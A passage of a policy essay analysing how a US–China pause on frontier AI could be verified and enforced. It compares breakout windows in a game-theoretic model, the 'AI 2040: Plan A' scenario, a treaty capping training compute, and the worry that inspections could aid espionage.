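The game assumes a planned pause of 36 months. A follower that starts cheating after month 31.8 would not have time to catch up before the pause ends, so cheap monitoring lasts as long as it is needed.

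Each month of delay in responding to a breach shortens the agreement by about four months. Governments could reduce that delay by deciding in advance what counts as a breach and how they will respond.

When both sides do matching safety research, the pause becomes safer, so both have more to lose by ending it. This makes a shorter response window acceptable, though it doesn't lengthen the window they have. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe under cooperation falls from 10 to 6.8 per cent, and the critical window falls from 6.89 to 5.44 months.

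The rows about the follower matter most for China, whose share of compute is closest to the table's 41 per cent case. In that case, the follower catches up in 7.6 months, only slightly longer than the critical window. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months and the pause could hold for between one and two years. Cheaper monitoring might therefore decide whether a pause between the United States and China could last long enough to be useful.

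If the two countries are equal in capability, a country that cheats is ahead at once, and no monitoring could prevent that. How long the pause holds then depends on how big a lead would be decisive. It holds for 12.4 months if a decisive lead is 12 months, but never starts if six months is enough.

The threat to restart also has to be believable. In the game, restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6, so a country that catches its rival will restart. But Gan's wider scenario gives a race an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather let the cheating continue than join in, and its rival would know this. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to be believable, but the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. The pause is therefore hardest to enforce when a race is most dangerous, which is a good reason for an agreement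 to include responses other than racing, such as sanctions.

### Plan A and its covert project

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario of what the group thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. They raise a shared ceiling on capability, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The authors put the odds of something like this happening at 5 to 20 per cent, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

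Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group expects to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips and assumes China uses the other 1.5 per cent to cheat. One branch of the scenario follows a covert Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 200 million worldwide.

Such a project would be large by today's standards, able to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about a month. The AI Futures Project still expects it to be slow, because the rest of the world would have far more compute. The group's *Plan A* estimates, in a list of open questions, that cutting research compute tenfold makes progress about six times slower, with a range of 3.5 to eight.

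That estimate gives a rough idea of how long a covert project would take. In the scenario, about half the world's chips, or 100 million, do AI research. A covert project with 1.5 per cent of all chips would have 3 million, 33 times fewer. If the group's estimate holds over such a large gap, work that takes a year at full speed would take the covert project about 15 years, with a range of seven to 24. This agrees with Alexander's figure of more than a decade. With only 500,000 chips it would take about 60 years, though a real project would be faster because it could read other people's published research. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that the authors overwhelmingly expect the covert project to fail if verification works as planned.

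Gan's follower has similarly little research capacity of its own but needs only 12 months, mainly because it has much less to do. It only has to pass the leader's frozen models, which are six months ahead, and it can copy from them as it catches up. Plan A's covert project has to reach superintelligence, with nobody ahead of it to copy.

In Gan's model, too, a follower slows sharply once it passes the leader. Even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the leader still finishes the dangerous period first. The 12-month window therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example to launch an attack. If only superintelligence is decisive, the window is probably years long.

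A country could also break the agreement openly, by expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips. The breach would be obvious, but other countries would have much less time to respond. If China still had 15 per cent of the world's compute in 2029, it would have 30 million H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run 100 times the size of Grok 4's in about seven weeks.

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project deliberately lets compute keep growing while governments restrict new methods, because methods, unlike chips, leak to covert projects. This would make a pause quicker to break. The researcher Tom Davidson calls the growing stock of restricted chips "dry tinder", since companies could quickly turn it to capability research if the deal collapsed. The AI Futures Project accepts that limiting compute instead might be easier to enforce.

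### A treaty that caps training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a stricter agreement, drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development to halt. The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the number used to train the original GPT-4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

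Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to a declared site, and would update the list at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to do 10^22 operations. At that rate, reaching the ban's threshold would take two years, and a run the size of Grok 4's would take a thousand years.

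These limits weaken as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, then three years from now 16 chips could do what takes about 430 today. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress.

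They would therefore ban research that improves general AI models. They think inspectors could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that governments would have to weigh the security risks of such checks against the confidence they provide. A research ban would be much harder to verify than a count of chips, because people can come up with good ideas without a data centre.

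Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips shortens breakout time. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and relies on inspection and the will to enforce the rules.

| | *AI 2040: Plan A* | Scher and colleagues' treaty |
|---|---|---|
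| Limit | A shared ceiling on capability, then a pause from 2035 to 2040 | No training above 10^24 operations |
| Chips | Keep growing in monitored sites | Stay in monitored sites |
| Main way the window shrinks | More chips available for an open breach | Better methods for small clusters |
| Time for a covert project | More than a decade | Depends on how well the research ban works |
| Length | Until about 2040 | Possibly decades |

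The treaty would also need to include other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### Why a fixed standard doesn't work

The Iran deal could aim to keep breakout time at one year because it capped both centrifuges and enriched uranium. The centrifuge limits were due to loosen after about a decade, and breakout time would then have fallen.

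A pause that stops training but lets chips accumulate is like a deal that stops enrichment but lets a country keep installing centrifuges. Gan finds that a follower that starts cheating 12 months into such a pause catches up 8.61 months later. Inspectors who detected the cheating after ten months would meet a one-year detection standard but still be too late.

Negotiators could tighten the standard over time, for example by requiring inspectors to find a breach within six months in the first year and three in the second. They could also cap the number of chips, which would stop chip growth from shortening a rival's breakout time but would cost companies far more. If they did neither, they would have to end the pause earlier.

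### Whether inspection itself is a threat

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspectors who see enough to confirm that a rival is complying may also learn where it is vulnerable. A government may then prefer no agreement to one that helps its enemy plan a war. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) illustrates this argument with the 1963 dispute over inspections for secret nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. They never agreed, and that year's test ban left out underground tests, the ones that most needed inspecting.

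Vaynman and Volpe object to AI treaties on the same grounds, since civil and military AI often share a system. An inspector checking one training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and how a company organises its most valuable work. As analysis improves, a rival could also extract more secrets from records it already has. Governments would respond by sharing less, which would leave more doubt about compliance and lead the other side to demand more access.

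Gan's game includes only the money and staff that monitoring takes, not the risk of spying. If the fear of spying raised the total cost of monitoring by more than about three quarters, the pause could never start, even with the follower in Gan's main example.

Daley proposes designing monitoring to reveal only whether a country is complying. Chips might, for example, use cryptography to show that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing what was trained. Experts from both countries could test in advance what each method misses and what it leaks, before negotiating positions harden. Scientists spent two decades on similar trials for the nuclear test ban, which is far too slow for AI. Daley accepts that some secrets will leak, and that testing cannot settle how much risk a government should tolerate.

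Dodge and Hochberg would reject even a well-designed system. They expect American companies to obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, and they expect China to cheat. China also gains from slowing the country ahead of it. Alexander argues that this would lead China to agree, since an enforced tie is better than losing. China's weaker position therefore makes it more willing to agree, but it also means the United States would give up more. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their treaty.

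Daley suggests a smaller bargain in which each country declares its large training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them, with no limits on the runs themselves. This would reduce surprise and give both sides practice at inspection. A country that expected a short lead to bring lasting dominance would still have little reason to join.

By late 2026, American and Chinese leaders had not gone even that far in public. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the two governments would hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for incidents. The channel could help with the second step of a response, judging what an ambiguous event means.

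After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said AI should stay under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) adds that the American treasury secretary described an unwritten agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. None of these accounts mentions training limits, chip counts or inspections.
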